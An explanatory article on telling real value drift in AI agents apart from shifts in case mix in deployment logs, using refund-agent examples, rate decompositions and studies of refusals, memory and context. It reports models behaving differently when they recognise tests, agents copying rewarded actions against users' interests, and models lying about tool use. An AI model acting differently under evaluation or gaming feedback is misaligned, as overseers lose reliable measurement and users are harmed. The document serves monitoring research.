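# Detecting change in an AI agent's values from comparable situations in its deployment logs

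## Why a change in an agent's behavior may not be a change in the agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. Agents can use tools, browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other agents, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization. A coding agent may work on a repository for hours. A customer-service agent reads a complaint, looks up the order and decides whether to issue a refund.

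Most agents get the same kinds of request repeatedly, and the companies that run them usually keep records. A *deployment log* is the record of what users asked, what information the agent had and what it did in real use. The agent's part of the log is mostly tool calls and outputs, which are the actions that monitoring systems review, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Some logs also include the reasoning text that the model wrote as it worked.

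A log rarely covers all of an agent's traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from people who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with files attached.

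If an agent does something twice as often in its September log as in its March log, the difference does not establish that its values have changed, or even that the agent has changed. A *value* here is a standing priority that guides the agent's choices across situations, such as the weight it gives to a customer's distress against the company's rules. Values are distinct from the agent's beliefs, its abilities and the instructions it has received. *Value drift* is a change in an agent's values over time.

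### How an agent can change while in use

Agents do change, most obviously when there is a change in the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers update models under unchanged names. Businesses also fine-tune models (train them further) for specialized work. Such updates can affect behavior far from the task that motivated them. Kaplan cites an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found it misaligned on questions unrelated to code.

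An agent can also change while its weights stay fixed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists memory entries, tool definitions, skill libraries and workflow rules among what an agent may update from its own experience. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examines two such systems. In one of them, ReasoningBank, the agent stores reasoning strategies from past tasks. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves the relevant strategies and inserts them into the model's context, the text the model processes when it responds. The agent's past tasks therefore affect how it handles new ones.

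An agent's memory can change its behavior gradually. Many systems save space by summarizing old memories, then summarizing the summaries, and each round loses detail. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the case of a user's preference whose recorded strength shifts under repeated summarizing, and warns that biases building up in memory can pull an agent away from its original instructions. The change can also be sudden. In one experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent with a growing memory of past successes and failures stayed about as safe as before until round 60, when its safety collapsed. To illustrate the general problem, the same paper describes a service agent that starts offering refunds nobody requested.

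Even without long-term memory, an agent accumulates context during a long task, so at its two hundredth step it responds to a great deal of text that was absent at the first. Before comparing anything, the analyst has to decide whether memory and context are part of the agent or part of its surroundings.

An agent's settings can also change its behavior, or hide a change in the agent itself. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful advice from 0% to 100%. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model's answers looked like those of a model trained on correct advice even when 75% of the training advice was harmful. The change appeared only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave answers that worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. An operator who turned reasoning off to save money could therefore see the agent's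 behavior shift even though its weights had not changed.

### Two ways to move the same rate

A *situation* is everything relevant that the agent faced before it acted, as far as it counts as outside the agent. An *action* is the scored decision that the agent took in the situation, such as refusing or granting a request. Let $p_t(s)$ be the share of situation $s$ among all those the agent meets in period $t$. Let $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$ when it faces $s$. The shares make up the *case mix*, and the probabilities are the agent's *conditional behavior*. The overall rate of the action is then

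$$R_t(a) = \sum_s p_t(s)\,\pi_t(a \mid s).$$

A change in the agent that affects its actions must change $\pi$ for at least some situations. $R$ can change even when $\pi$ stays the same, because $p$ can change.

A hypothetical customer-service agent is allowed to grant refunds outside the company's rules. It grants 60% of requests that come with proof of hardship, such as a layoff notice, and 10% of those that don't. In March it receives 1,000 requests, 200 of them with proof. It grants 120 of those and 80 of the other 800, for an overall rate of 20%. By September a large local employer has closed, and 600 of the 1,000 requests come with proof. The agent grants 360 of those and 40 of the other 400. The overall rate has doubled to 40% because more requests come with proof, even though the agent has not changed.

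A real change in the agent could have produced the same figure. Suppose September's requests had looked just like March's, but an update had made the agent more lenient, so that it granted 80% of requests with proof and 30% of those without. It would also have granted 400 refunds.

| | Requests with proof | Requests without proof | Granted with proof | Granted without proof | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
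| March | 200 | 800 | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| September, same agent | 600 | 400 | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| September, more lenient agent | 200 | 800 | 80% | 30% | 40% |

A manager who saw only the last column could not tell the two Septembers apart. Someone with the middle columns could, and the arithmetic for doing so is old. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa introduced it in 1955 for comparing populations. With $a$ left out for brevity, the difference between periods 1 and 2 splits exactly into two sums:

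$$R_2 - R_1 = \sum_s \big(p_2(s) - p_1(s)\big)\,\frac{\pi_1(s) + \pi_2(s)}{2} \;+\; \sum_s \frac{p_1(s) + p_2(s)}{2}\,\big(\pi_2(s) - \pi_1(s)\big).$$

The first sum is the part due to the case mix, and the second is the part due to conditional behavior. For the unchanged agent the first sum is $0.4 \times 0.6 - 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.20$ and the second is zero, so the case mix accounts for all 20 percentage points. For the lenient agent the first sum is zero and the second is $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.20$.

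The two parts can also have opposite effects, and the overall rate then misleads about the direction of the difference as well as its size. For example, in Australian health surveys from 2004–05, Indigenous Australians had more long-term circulatory disease than the general population in every age group over 24, including 5% against 2% at ages 25 to 34 and 42% against 33% from age 55. Yet their overall rate was lower, 12% against 18%, because their population was younger. In the same way, an agent could become stricter with every kind of request and still grant more refunds in total. Even a steady overall rate can hide a change in the agent, because a shift in the case mix can cancel it out.

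The formula simplifies by treating the case mix as independent of the agent's behavior. Customers who hear that an agent is generous may well send it more requests. The split remains exact when that happens, but some of the change in $p$ is then an indirect effect of the agent's own conduct.

### Why not send the agent the same questions every month?

The easiest way to keep the case mix constant is to choose the cases. A *probe* is a test question or task sent to the agent to measure it. If the company sent its refund agent the same hundred made-up requests each month, $p$ could not vary, and any change in the results beyond chance would come from $\pi$. Kaplan built a careful version of this for general dispositions. One of its batteries has 30 questions about whether a model accepts shutdown or modification by its operator, each in six paraphrases. Two samples from an unchanged model showed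 no difference, and the method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points.

All this assumes that the agent treats a probe as it would a customer. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that a model may state this recognition in its output or reasoning, or the recognition may appear only in its internal states.

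Williams and colleagues measured how recognizable tests are. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on six groups of evaluations, some for misbehavior such as scheming and some for abilities such as coding and mathematics. In separate calls, GPT-5.2 then read the full record of each run and classified it as ordinary use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9 to 100% of the runs in every group as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of 300,000 production conversations. It mostly cited obvious formatting cues in its reasoning, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. The production conversations it misclassified came largely from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

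That experiment shows what a model can detect when asked, not what it notices unprompted. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment evaluation in its reasoning in 26.8% of the scheming tests and 1.2% of the tests for cheating on tasks. In production, the figure was 0.018%.

Newer models appear to raise the possibility that they are being evaluated much more often. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the rounds of one of AISI's pre-release tests, the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), though it did not necessarily conclude that it was. Discarding the tests that a model openly flags would still leave those it recognizes without saying so. In earlier AISI testing, described in IAPS's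 *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

An agent's recognition that it is being tested would do little harm to drift detection if its effect stayed constant. If an agent always granted five percentage points fewer refunds under test, the measured rate would be wrong every month, but the change from month to month would still be right. That change becomes unreliable when recognition, or the agent's response to it, varies between measurements. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some evidence that this happens. It tested two successive Anthropic models on a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Without the line, Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of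 runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. With the line, the shares were 53% and 7%. The apparent improvement was thus 23 points without the line and 46 with it. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it illustrates an error that a monthly battery of probes could not reveal by itself.

However, Kaplan found that the probes that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, although this was in two small models with deliberately induced drift. Tests can also be hard to spot. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new responses to real past conversations, their detector classed only 5.12% of the results as evaluations, about the same share as in production. So probes are still worth sending. Adding natural situations, meaning requests that real users bring for their own reasons, removes most of the remaining doubt because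 these requests don't have to be made to look real.

### What natural situations cost

The drawback is that nobody controls which natural situations occur. Williams and colleagues list world events, new tools, privacy updates and seasonal habits among the things that change what people bring to a model. The refund agent's requests could change because a factory closes, or because a new button makes it easier to attach a document. Such shifts happen in practice while the model stays the same, and they can be large.

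Some situations will also be missing from one period or both. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million, as Williams and colleagues observe. Deliberate tests are better for cases that rare. Two requests that look alike in the log may also have differed in some way that nobody recorded. If customers sent stronger proof in September than in March, an unchanged agent could grant more of those requests, and the comparison within the "with proof" group would wrongly suggest that the agent had changed.

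The analyst first defines the agent, the situation and the action, then finds similar situations in both periods and adjusts for the remaining differences. The analyst next calculates how strong an unrecorded change in users or tasks would have to be to explain away the result, and then checks the estimate, for example by giving logged situations to another version of the agent. The last step is to ask whether the change in behavior means a change in values. Most of these steps come from other fields, and few studies have applied the whole sequence to a drifting agent.

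## How far behavior rates move when the model stays the same

The refund agent's doubled rate was a made-up example, but in a real log, the refusal rate of one unchanged model tripled in about four months. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) checked this trend as a possible source of error while studying whether people abandon a chatbot after it refuses a request.

### A refusal rate that tripled

The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection whose creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to share the chats. Each record includes the time, a scrambled form of the user's IP address and the exact name of the model version that replied. These names let Kireyev separate the chats from each *frozen snapshot*, a model version whose weights do not change while it is in use.

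The largest group contains 36,410 English conversations with the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-4-Turbo. Each opened with a message that OpenAI's moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky. A second language model judged whether the first reply was a refusal. The snapshot's refusal rate rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% by March 2024. The settings that control randomness stayed at their defaults in more than 99% of the conversations, so they can't account for the rise.

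A changed case mix could plausibly move the refusal rate that much. Suppose the snapshot refused 90% of one kind of message and 5% of all others. If the first kind grew from 4% of the traffic to 24%, the overall refusal rate would rise from about 8% to about 25%. That is a big shift in traffic, but this log could contain one, because about 93% of the conversations came from IP addresses that appear more than once, and some users send the same request repeatedly. For example, one request for a cartoon episode appears word for word in ten conversations, and the snapshot refused it in nine of them.

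Kireyev's more direct evidence also came from a statistical model, which estimates the probability of refusal from a conversation's opening message. Its inputs are the moderation score and an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the content of the text. The model's AUC (area under the curve) is the share of randomly chosen pairs, each with one refused and one answered conversation, in which it gives the refused one the higher probability. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. This model scored 0.90, and adding the conversation's date as an input changed the score by less than 0.001.

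The date of a message barely helped to rank the pairs, which fits Kireyev's explanation that the content of the messages already accounted for the rise in refusals. If the snapshot had become much stricter with the same requests, it would have been more likely to refuse a message sent in March than a matching one from November, and the date would have helped more.

The test could still have missed a smaller change in conditional behavior, because AUC is an insensitive measure when the message alone already ranks 90% of pairs correctly. For a rough calculation, assume that the scores of refused and answered messages follow two bell curves of equal width. If refusals had jumped from 8.4% to 25.4% halfway through the period, with no change in the messages, adding the date would have raised the AUC from 0.90 to about 0.91. The result therefore counts against the idea that the snapshot produced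 the whole rise. But a 40% increase in the odds of refusal for every message, enough to turn a 16% chance of refusal into 21%, would have added just under 0.001.

A better measure would not close the second gap, which arises because a message's content can reveal its date. If users sent only story requests in November and only role-play requests in March, the type of request would identify the month. Adding the date would then not improve the prediction, even if the model had become stricter in between. Real traffic is less extreme, but a 1,024-number description of each message can still contain a good deal of information about when the user sent it.

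The evidence that the model stayed the same is also indirect, since it rests on the version name in the log. That name rules out a swap between snapshots, but not a change in OpenAI's software around the model. A change in the mix of cases is still the best explanation for most of the rise. Confirming this would require comparing how the snapshot handled the same kinds of request in both months.

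### Where the changes in traffic come from

A case mix can change because existing users start asking for different things or because different people arrive. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) separated these two causes for Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot. They sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day between April and September 2024 to represent the whole population, and followed 11,905 randomly chosen users through all their conversations in the same months. They used GPT-4o-mini to sort each conversation by what the user was trying to do, and repeated the analysis on WildChat for March 2023 to August 2024.

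| What the user wanted | Bing Copilot, start | Bing Copilot, end | WildChat, start | WildChat, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a simple fact | 62.4% | 49.2% | 32.2% | 16.6% |
| Gather information on a more complex question | 12.7% | 19.2% | 22.7% | 11.3% |
| Generate text | 6.1% | 11.6% | 22.8% | 55.3% |
| Find a website | 5.3% | 1.7% | almost none | almost none |

Simple lookups fell from nearly two thirds of Copilot's tasks to about half in half a year. If an agent refused 1% of lookups and 5% of everything else, that shift alone would raise its refusal rate by a fifth, from 2.5% to 3.0%. An analyst can't correct for such shifts with a trend measured on another service, because trends can differ between services. Information gathering became more common on Copilot but less common in WildChat.

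Individual Copilot users changed only about a third as much as the population did overall. Their sentences, for example, grew 6 to 10% longer over their time on the service. Hicke and Tomlinson traced most of the difference to new users. Among people who had used Copilot on only one to four days, those who first appeared later already behaved like the later population.

These trends may differ in size across Copilot's full traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everyone who had used Copilot in the first three months of 2024 so that they could study people near the start of their use. Their April sample therefore consists almost entirely of new users, while the service also had established ones. The study also measured what people asked for, not how Copilot responded, so it provides direct evidence about the case mix but not about conditional behavior.

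New traffic can also come from software. The number of conversations per day in WildChat spikes late in its collection period, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that the spike came from prompts built from identical templates, for jobs such as translation. Someone had apparently connected software to the free chatbot, so Hicke and Tomlinson excluded everything from September 2024 onward. A company's agent could see a similar jump if one large customer automated its requests.

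### Do new models move the rates further than users do?

If every new model version changed behavior far more than users do, an analyst could ignore small movements in behavior rates and treat large ones as changes in the agent. Williams and colleagues' data on OpenAI's GPT-5 series allow a test of this idea. They tracked weekly rates of misbehavior, such as producing hateful content or lying about using a tool, and expressed each difference as a factor, so that a doubling and a halving both count as 2. They compared the variation within a single model's deployment with the change from one model to the next.

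The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between neighboring deployments. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were larger, so the biggest differences came with new models. A typical category changes little when a new model arrives, but a few change a great deal, which helps explain both results. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, for example, hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 cases per 100,000 responses, while unsafe answers about self-harm stayed at about 5.5.

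The comparison's main weakness, which Williams and colleagues point out, is that OpenAI updated the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) and made other adjustments while each model was in use. Some of the variation within a deployment may therefore come from OpenAI rather than users. The researchers also left out GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little of its deployment.

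Chance probably contributes too. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. A misbehavior that occurs 10 times per 100,000 responses would turn up once or twice in a typical week, so chance alone could easily double or halve its observed weekly rate.

Another result from the same work avoids the system-prompt problem. The researchers had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from two different deployments under the same conditions, a method known as replay. Misbehavior rates differed between the two sets of conversations by a factor of about 2.5 at most. One set contained earlier replies by GPT-5.2, so the difference isn't purely an effect of users. But the result suggests that the source of the conversations can more than double the rate of a rare behavior when the model and its settings stay fixed.

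In Kireyev's data, the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 refused 4.1% of risky messages, the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-4-Turbo 16.3%, and the January 2024 snapshot 9.3%. But the November snapshot's refusal rate moved by 17 percentage points while it was in use, more than the average changed between either pair of successive snapshots. The averages alone are therefore not enough to conclude that OpenAI made the models stricter and then relaxed them.

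The versions probably did differ. When Kireyev compared only messages in the band with the highest moderation scores, the three snapshots refused 11%, 42% and 26%. The comparison is rough because that band still covers many kinds of request, but it holds one important feature of the case mix nearly constant, and the pattern remains. The overall averages alone could not have provided this evidence.

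### Sorting by topic may not settle the question

Holding the topic constant can still leave much of a change in behavior rates unexplained, as one study shows. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with *disempowerment potential*, in which Anthropic's assistant Claude might undermine a user's own judgment. Claude might do this by confirming a delusion, ruling on who is right in a relationship or scripting a personal message that the user then sends unchanged.

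Disempowerment potential is much more common in some topics than in others. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, it was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. If a tenth of all traffic moved from software development to relationships and lifestyle, the overall rate would rise by about 0.7 percentage points even if Claude did not change.

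Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so to study the trend, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. High-risk topics also made up a growing share of the sample, but the rate rose within those topics too, so the shift between topics can't be the whole explanation.

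Sharma and colleagues found that the second sum in the formula for splitting a change was above zero when each $s$ was a topic. This doesn't by itself point to Claude as the source of the change, because one topic can cover very different situations. "Relationships" includes both requests for date ideas and messages from people in the middle of a breakdown, and the balance between the two can change while the topic's share stays the same. Signs of vulnerability among users became much more common during the year, perhaps because people grew more willing to confide in Claude or because more vulnerable people started leaving ratings.

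Ratings can also skew the log, because users choose which conversations enter it. In its summary of the research, Anthropic gives the example of a model becoming more capable. Users then have fewer basic failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the feedback even if they are no more common in ordinary use.

It's also unclear from the timing whether a change in the model caused the rise. The sharpest rise came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which fits that explanation. Sharma and colleagues note that it built up over several months, whereas a release by itself should produce a sudden jump. Their argument has some force, but users switching to a new model over several weeks would also produce a gradual rise.

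Anthropic reports that flattery and undue agreement, the most common way Claude reinforces false beliefs, have both declined from one generation of its models to the next. This counts against the simple explanation that the rate of disempowerment potential rose because Claude became more eager to please. Anthropic could not say why the rate rose, which is reasonable because the data are not enough to tell whether Claude or its users changed.

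### Counting values has the same problem

An analyst might count the values an agent expresses instead of its actions. Huang, Durmus and colleagues did this for Claude in *Values in the Wild* (2025). They took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, kept the 308,210 in which the reply called for judgment more than facts, and had a language model label the values in each. They defined a value broadly, as any consideration about what is good or important that appeared to have influenced the reply. This produced a list of 3,307 values, from "helpfulness" to "filial piety".

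The values that appeared depended heavily on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common when people wanted relationship advice, "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events, and "human agency" when they discussed the ethics of technology. Even for "transparency", whose frequency varied least between tasks, the standard deviation across tasks was larger than the average. More than 90% of the conversations were with a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all of them took place within eight days, so drift can't explain these differences.

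The values Claude expressed also depended on the user's values. Claude expressed the same value as the user in about 20% of conversations where it supported what the user wanted, but in only about 1% of those where it strongly resisted. When it resisted, it tended to express opposing values. For instance, users who valued deception were often trying to obtain harmful content, and Claude responded with "honesty" and "harm prevention". If many more such users arrived, Claude would look more concerned with preventing harm, even though it might be treating each request as before.

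The people who checked the labels found that when a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, the labeling model may record "religious devotion" as one of Claude's values. The count of that value then rises and falls with the number of people who ask for prayers.

Huang and colleagues had no data over time, so applying their results to trends is an inference, though a fairly safe one, because a count that depends on the task will change when the tasks change. Labeling can also obscure a priority that stays the same across situations. An agent could show the same concern for people's welfare in a divorce and in a dispute about workplace safety, and a labeling model could give it a different name each time. A change in the counts therefore doesn't establish a change in conditional behavior, let alone value drift.

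### What to conclude from a raw trend

If the scoring method stayed the same and the change is too large to be chance, a raw trend shows that the overall rate changed in the recorded traffic. An operator may need to act on such a change whatever its cause. If refusals triple, for example, far more users leave without an answer.

The trend alone is very weak evidence about whether the agent changed. The rate for one GPT-4-Turbo snapshot tripled while the model stayed the same, so no change in the rate, however large, can settle the question.

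A sudden jump on the day of an update is stronger evidence of a change in the model than a slow climb, because the mix of users usually changes gradually. The analyst still has to check what else happened that day, since a launch can attract new customers and an operator may rewrite the agent's instructions when it replaces the model.

When the raw rate of a behavior changes over time, it is useful to check whether the agent acted differently in the same kind of situation. The Claude study shows that matching situations by topic is too loose for this check. Before making the comparison, the analyst must also decide whether memory, context and standing instructions, such as those in OpenAI's system prompts, belong to the agent or to its situation.

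## Defining the agent, the situation and the action before comparing

Two analysts can read the same log and reach opposite conclusions about whether an agent has changed, and both can be right, if one counts the agent's memory as part of the agent and the other counts it as part of the situation. Before comparing, an analyst has to decide what counts as part of the agent, which moment in each conversation to compare, and how to label what the agent did.

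### Where the agent ends

Any definition of the agent includes the model's weights, but what else to include is a choice. *Your Agent May Misevolve* defines an agent by four parts that can change with experience: its model, memory, tools and workflow. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the model fixed and treats the text that builds up around it as an input. It represents a shift in behavior as a change from $p(a \mid x, \varnothing)$ to $p(a \mid x, c)$, where $x$ is a question, $a$ the chosen action and $c$ the accumulated context. An agent that picks up a habit from its memory has therefore changed under the first definition, but under the second it is the same agent in a new situation.

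One sensible way to separate the agent from the situation is by who controls each part. The operator writes the system prompt, and values are distinct from instructions, so a study of value drift should count the prompt as part of the situation. In practice, this often leaves no matching situations to compare, because operators tend to replace a prompt for everyone on the same day. If the prompt changed in June, for example, no request from September would match one from March. The analyst can then either compare only dates that share a prompt or report a combined change in the agent and its prompt.

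Tools that the operator supplies are also part of the situation because they determine the agent's options. An agent that gains a store-credit tool in June may issue fewer refunds simply because it has another way to help. Tools that the agent wrote for itself are more like its memory.

Stored memory is the hardest part to assign to either the agent or the situation, because it can include both preferences the customer gave and lessons from the agent's own past conduct, such as "refunds earn high ratings."

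Suppose the refund agent keeps the same weights all year and receives 800 requests without proof of hardship in March and another 800 in September. For each request, the system searches the agent's memory and may retrieve a lenient precedent, a stored case in which the agent bent the rules and the customer left a high rating. The agent grants 45% of requests when it has such a precedent in its context and 5% when it doesn't. In March the system finds a precedent for 100 of the requests. By September the memory holds more cases, and the system finds a precedent for 500.

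| Requests without proof | Granted in March | Granted in September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient precedent retrieved | 45 of 100 (45%) | 225 of 500 (45%) | none |
| No lenient precedent | 35 of 700 (5%) | 15 of 300 (5%) | none |
| All | 80 of 800 (10%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | +20 points |

An analyst who matches on the request alone finds that the agent has become three times as likely to grant it. One who also matches on the precedent finds no change. Let $q_t(m \mid x)$ be the probability that the system retrieves memory $m$ for request $x$ in period $t$. Then

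$$\pi_t(a \mid x) = \sum_m q_t(m \mid x)\,\pi_t(a \mid x, m).$$

Matching on the request alone measures the change on the left-hand side. If we also match on memory, we measure only the change in the last factor, and the estimate leaves out any change that came through $q$. In causal inference, memory is called a *mediator*, the first estimate corresponds to a total effect, and the second corresponds to a direct effect.

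When the agent wrote the memory itself, the estimate that leaves memory unmatched should come first, because it describes the agent that customers deal with. The estimate that matches memory helps to locate the cause. Here it would lead the company to clean up the memory and leave the model alone. The lenient precedents may have piled up because more desperate customers wrote in over the summer, but the agent would still have changed by September.

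### How much memory and context can change an action

The 20-point change in the example is invented, but experiments have produced larger ones. *Your Agent May Misevolve* tested seven models on 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a memory of past actions and the feedback they earned. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro copied what had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business. Without the memory, no model did so in any case. The researchers wrote these memories by hand to test for the problem, so the figure indicates how far memory can move an agent, which may be much further than it usually does. In the simulation where an agent's safety collapsed at round 60, a high rating for one unreasonable refund triggered the collapse.

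Memory can also make an agent stricter. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory risks, includes an agent that remembers that cheap gifts have no warranty and then rejects every request to repair a gift. In another scenario, an agent picks up a forum's claim about dishonest customers and starts automatically declining customers who often return items.

Context from the current session can have similar effects. Geng and colleagues asked models a set of questions, gave them a task, and then asked the same questions again. One task was a ten-round debate with another model about a moral dilemma or a safety-related request. In other tasks, the model read up to 80,000 words by or about political figures, or researched them on the web, and answered questions from political surveys before and after. The researchers recorded the models' stated positions and their actions, such as choosing a tool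 that implied a position. The table gives the share that changed.

| Model | Debate: stated | Debate: actions | Reading: stated | Reading: actions | Research: stated | Research: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
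| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 24.7% |

Models respond with some randomness, so some answers would change if a question were simply asked twice. Only 1.7% of GPT-5's stated positions changed after web research, so the noise in those must be small. Its actions are harder to interpret because they changed about equally often after reading and after research. Either both tasks had an effect, or roughly a tenth of its choices vary from one asking to the next. The debate figures are too large to be explained by randomness.

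When the researchers blanked out the sentences most closely related to each question, the shifts did not consistently shrink. This test covered only two models, but it suggests that an analyst who matches on context can't safely ignore the passages that aren't about refunds.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, isolated the effect of stored memory on an agent's next action. They gave eight models the same professional task with no memory, with neutral personal memories, or with memories of a trait irrelevant to the task. In one scenario, a user's habit of skimming novels led an agent to choose a quick validation instead of a comprehensive one before merging a large product catalog. Compared with their choices without memory, the models changed 38 to 83% of the critical settings for the worse when they had the trait memories, and 5 to 12% when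 they had neutral ones. The neutral condition is needed because having any memory at all can alter an action.

These are worst cases, because the researchers refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. They also gave two of the models memories from a different scenario with the same trait, which removed any shared wording. The excess over neutral memories was then 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

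*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer method, which tests single steps of a longer task. It restores the recorded state just before an action, neutralizes one retrieved memory and lets the agent continue with the same model, settings and random seed. It repeats each comparison three times and takes the majority result. The method is meant to catch planted memories, but an operator could apply it to a sample of September's refunds and count how many the agent no longer issues when the precedent is neutralized.

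### Match only on what came before the agent acted

A conversation's later turns are partly the agent's own work, and matching on them can hide the change that the analyst is looking for.

Suppose a customer writes, "My blender broke, but the return window has closed. Can I get my money back?" In March the agent replies that it is sorry but the window has closed. In September it asks, "Did anything make it hard to return the blender in time?" The customer then mentions losing a job, and the agent grants the refund.

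Suppose 1,000 customers open with this message each month. In March, 200 of them mention a hardship in their second message. In September, 600 do, because the agent now asks. In both months, the agent grants 60% of the requests that mention a hardship and 10% of those that don't. An analyst who pairs conversations by the second message finds the same rates in both months and concludes that nothing has changed. An analyst who pairs them by the opening message finds that the refund rate doubled from 20% to 40%. The figures are the same as in the closed factory example, but here the agent itself caused more customers to mention a hardship.

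Matching on a later turn can also make the agent's judgment appear to have changed when it hasn't. If the agent's first reply is colder in September than in March, perhaps only customers with strong cases will write back. The agent will then grant more second requests than it did in March, even if it judges them as before.

In causal inference, researchers avoid adjusting for *post-treatment variables*, which the treatment may have affected. Here the period is the treatment. The analyst may match only on features fixed before the agent's first relevant act, meaning the first thing it did that could affect the scored decision. Asking a question counts as a relevant act, and so does looking up an order if the agent can choose whether to look, but a standard greeting doesn't. If the software fetches the order automatically before the agent starts, the result is part of the situation.

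Kireyev followed this rule by scoring only the first reply in each conversation, since the histories diverge after that. Williams and colleagues held a conversation fixed up to a chosen point and regenerated only the next response. The fixed part can legitimately include earlier replies by a model, because this method tests only what the current model would do next from that exact point. It doesn't measure any change in how often the agent steers conversations to that point.

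For a long task, an analyst can score the first decision or the final outcome, as long as the matching uses only the starting conditions. The agent's memory counts as a starting condition because it exists before the customer writes. But it also contains the results of the agent's acts in earlier conversations, so the analyst can't decide whether to match on it from timing alone.

### Scoring both periods the same way

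Some actions can be identified without interpretation, such as whether the refund agent called the refund tool. Dabas and colleagues could likewise check tool settings with fixed rules. Deciding whether an agent pressured a customer is harder. For such judgments, researchers write a rubric, a set of definitions that settles borderline cases in advance, and have people or a language model apply it. A language model used this way is called a *model grader*, or judge.

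Grader agreement is a useful check, but a high percentage can mislead when refusals are rare, because most of the agreement comes from replies that are obviously not refusals. The two model graders in Kireyev's study agreed on 89% of first replies, but two graders that each marked a random 8% of replies as refusals would agree about 85% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini's general traffic, the second grader classed as compliance 82% of the replies that the first had classed as refusals. Kireyev suggests that this model gives many soft refusals, which decline the request but offer something else. An agent that moved from flat refusals to soft ones could therefore appear more permissive to one grader and unchanged to the other.

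Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers judged their model's value labels accurate 98.8% of the time. This is reassuring, but it is easier to accept a label a model has proposed than to arrive at the same label independently.

For tracking change, it matters less how many errors a grader makes than whether its errors stay the same. Let $r_t$ be the true refusal rate for one kind of request in period $t$, $h_t$ the share of real refusals that the grader catches, and $f_t$ the share of other replies that it wrongly marks as refusals. The measured rate is

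$$\tilde r_t = h_t r_t + f_t(1 - r_t).$$

If $h$ and $f$ stay constant, the measured change is $(h - f)(r_2 - r_1)$. For any grader better than chance, this has the same sign as the true change and is no larger in magnitude. But if the true rate stays at 10% and $h$ at 90% while $f$ rises from 2% to 6%, the measured rate rises from 10.8% to 14.4% although the agent has not changed.

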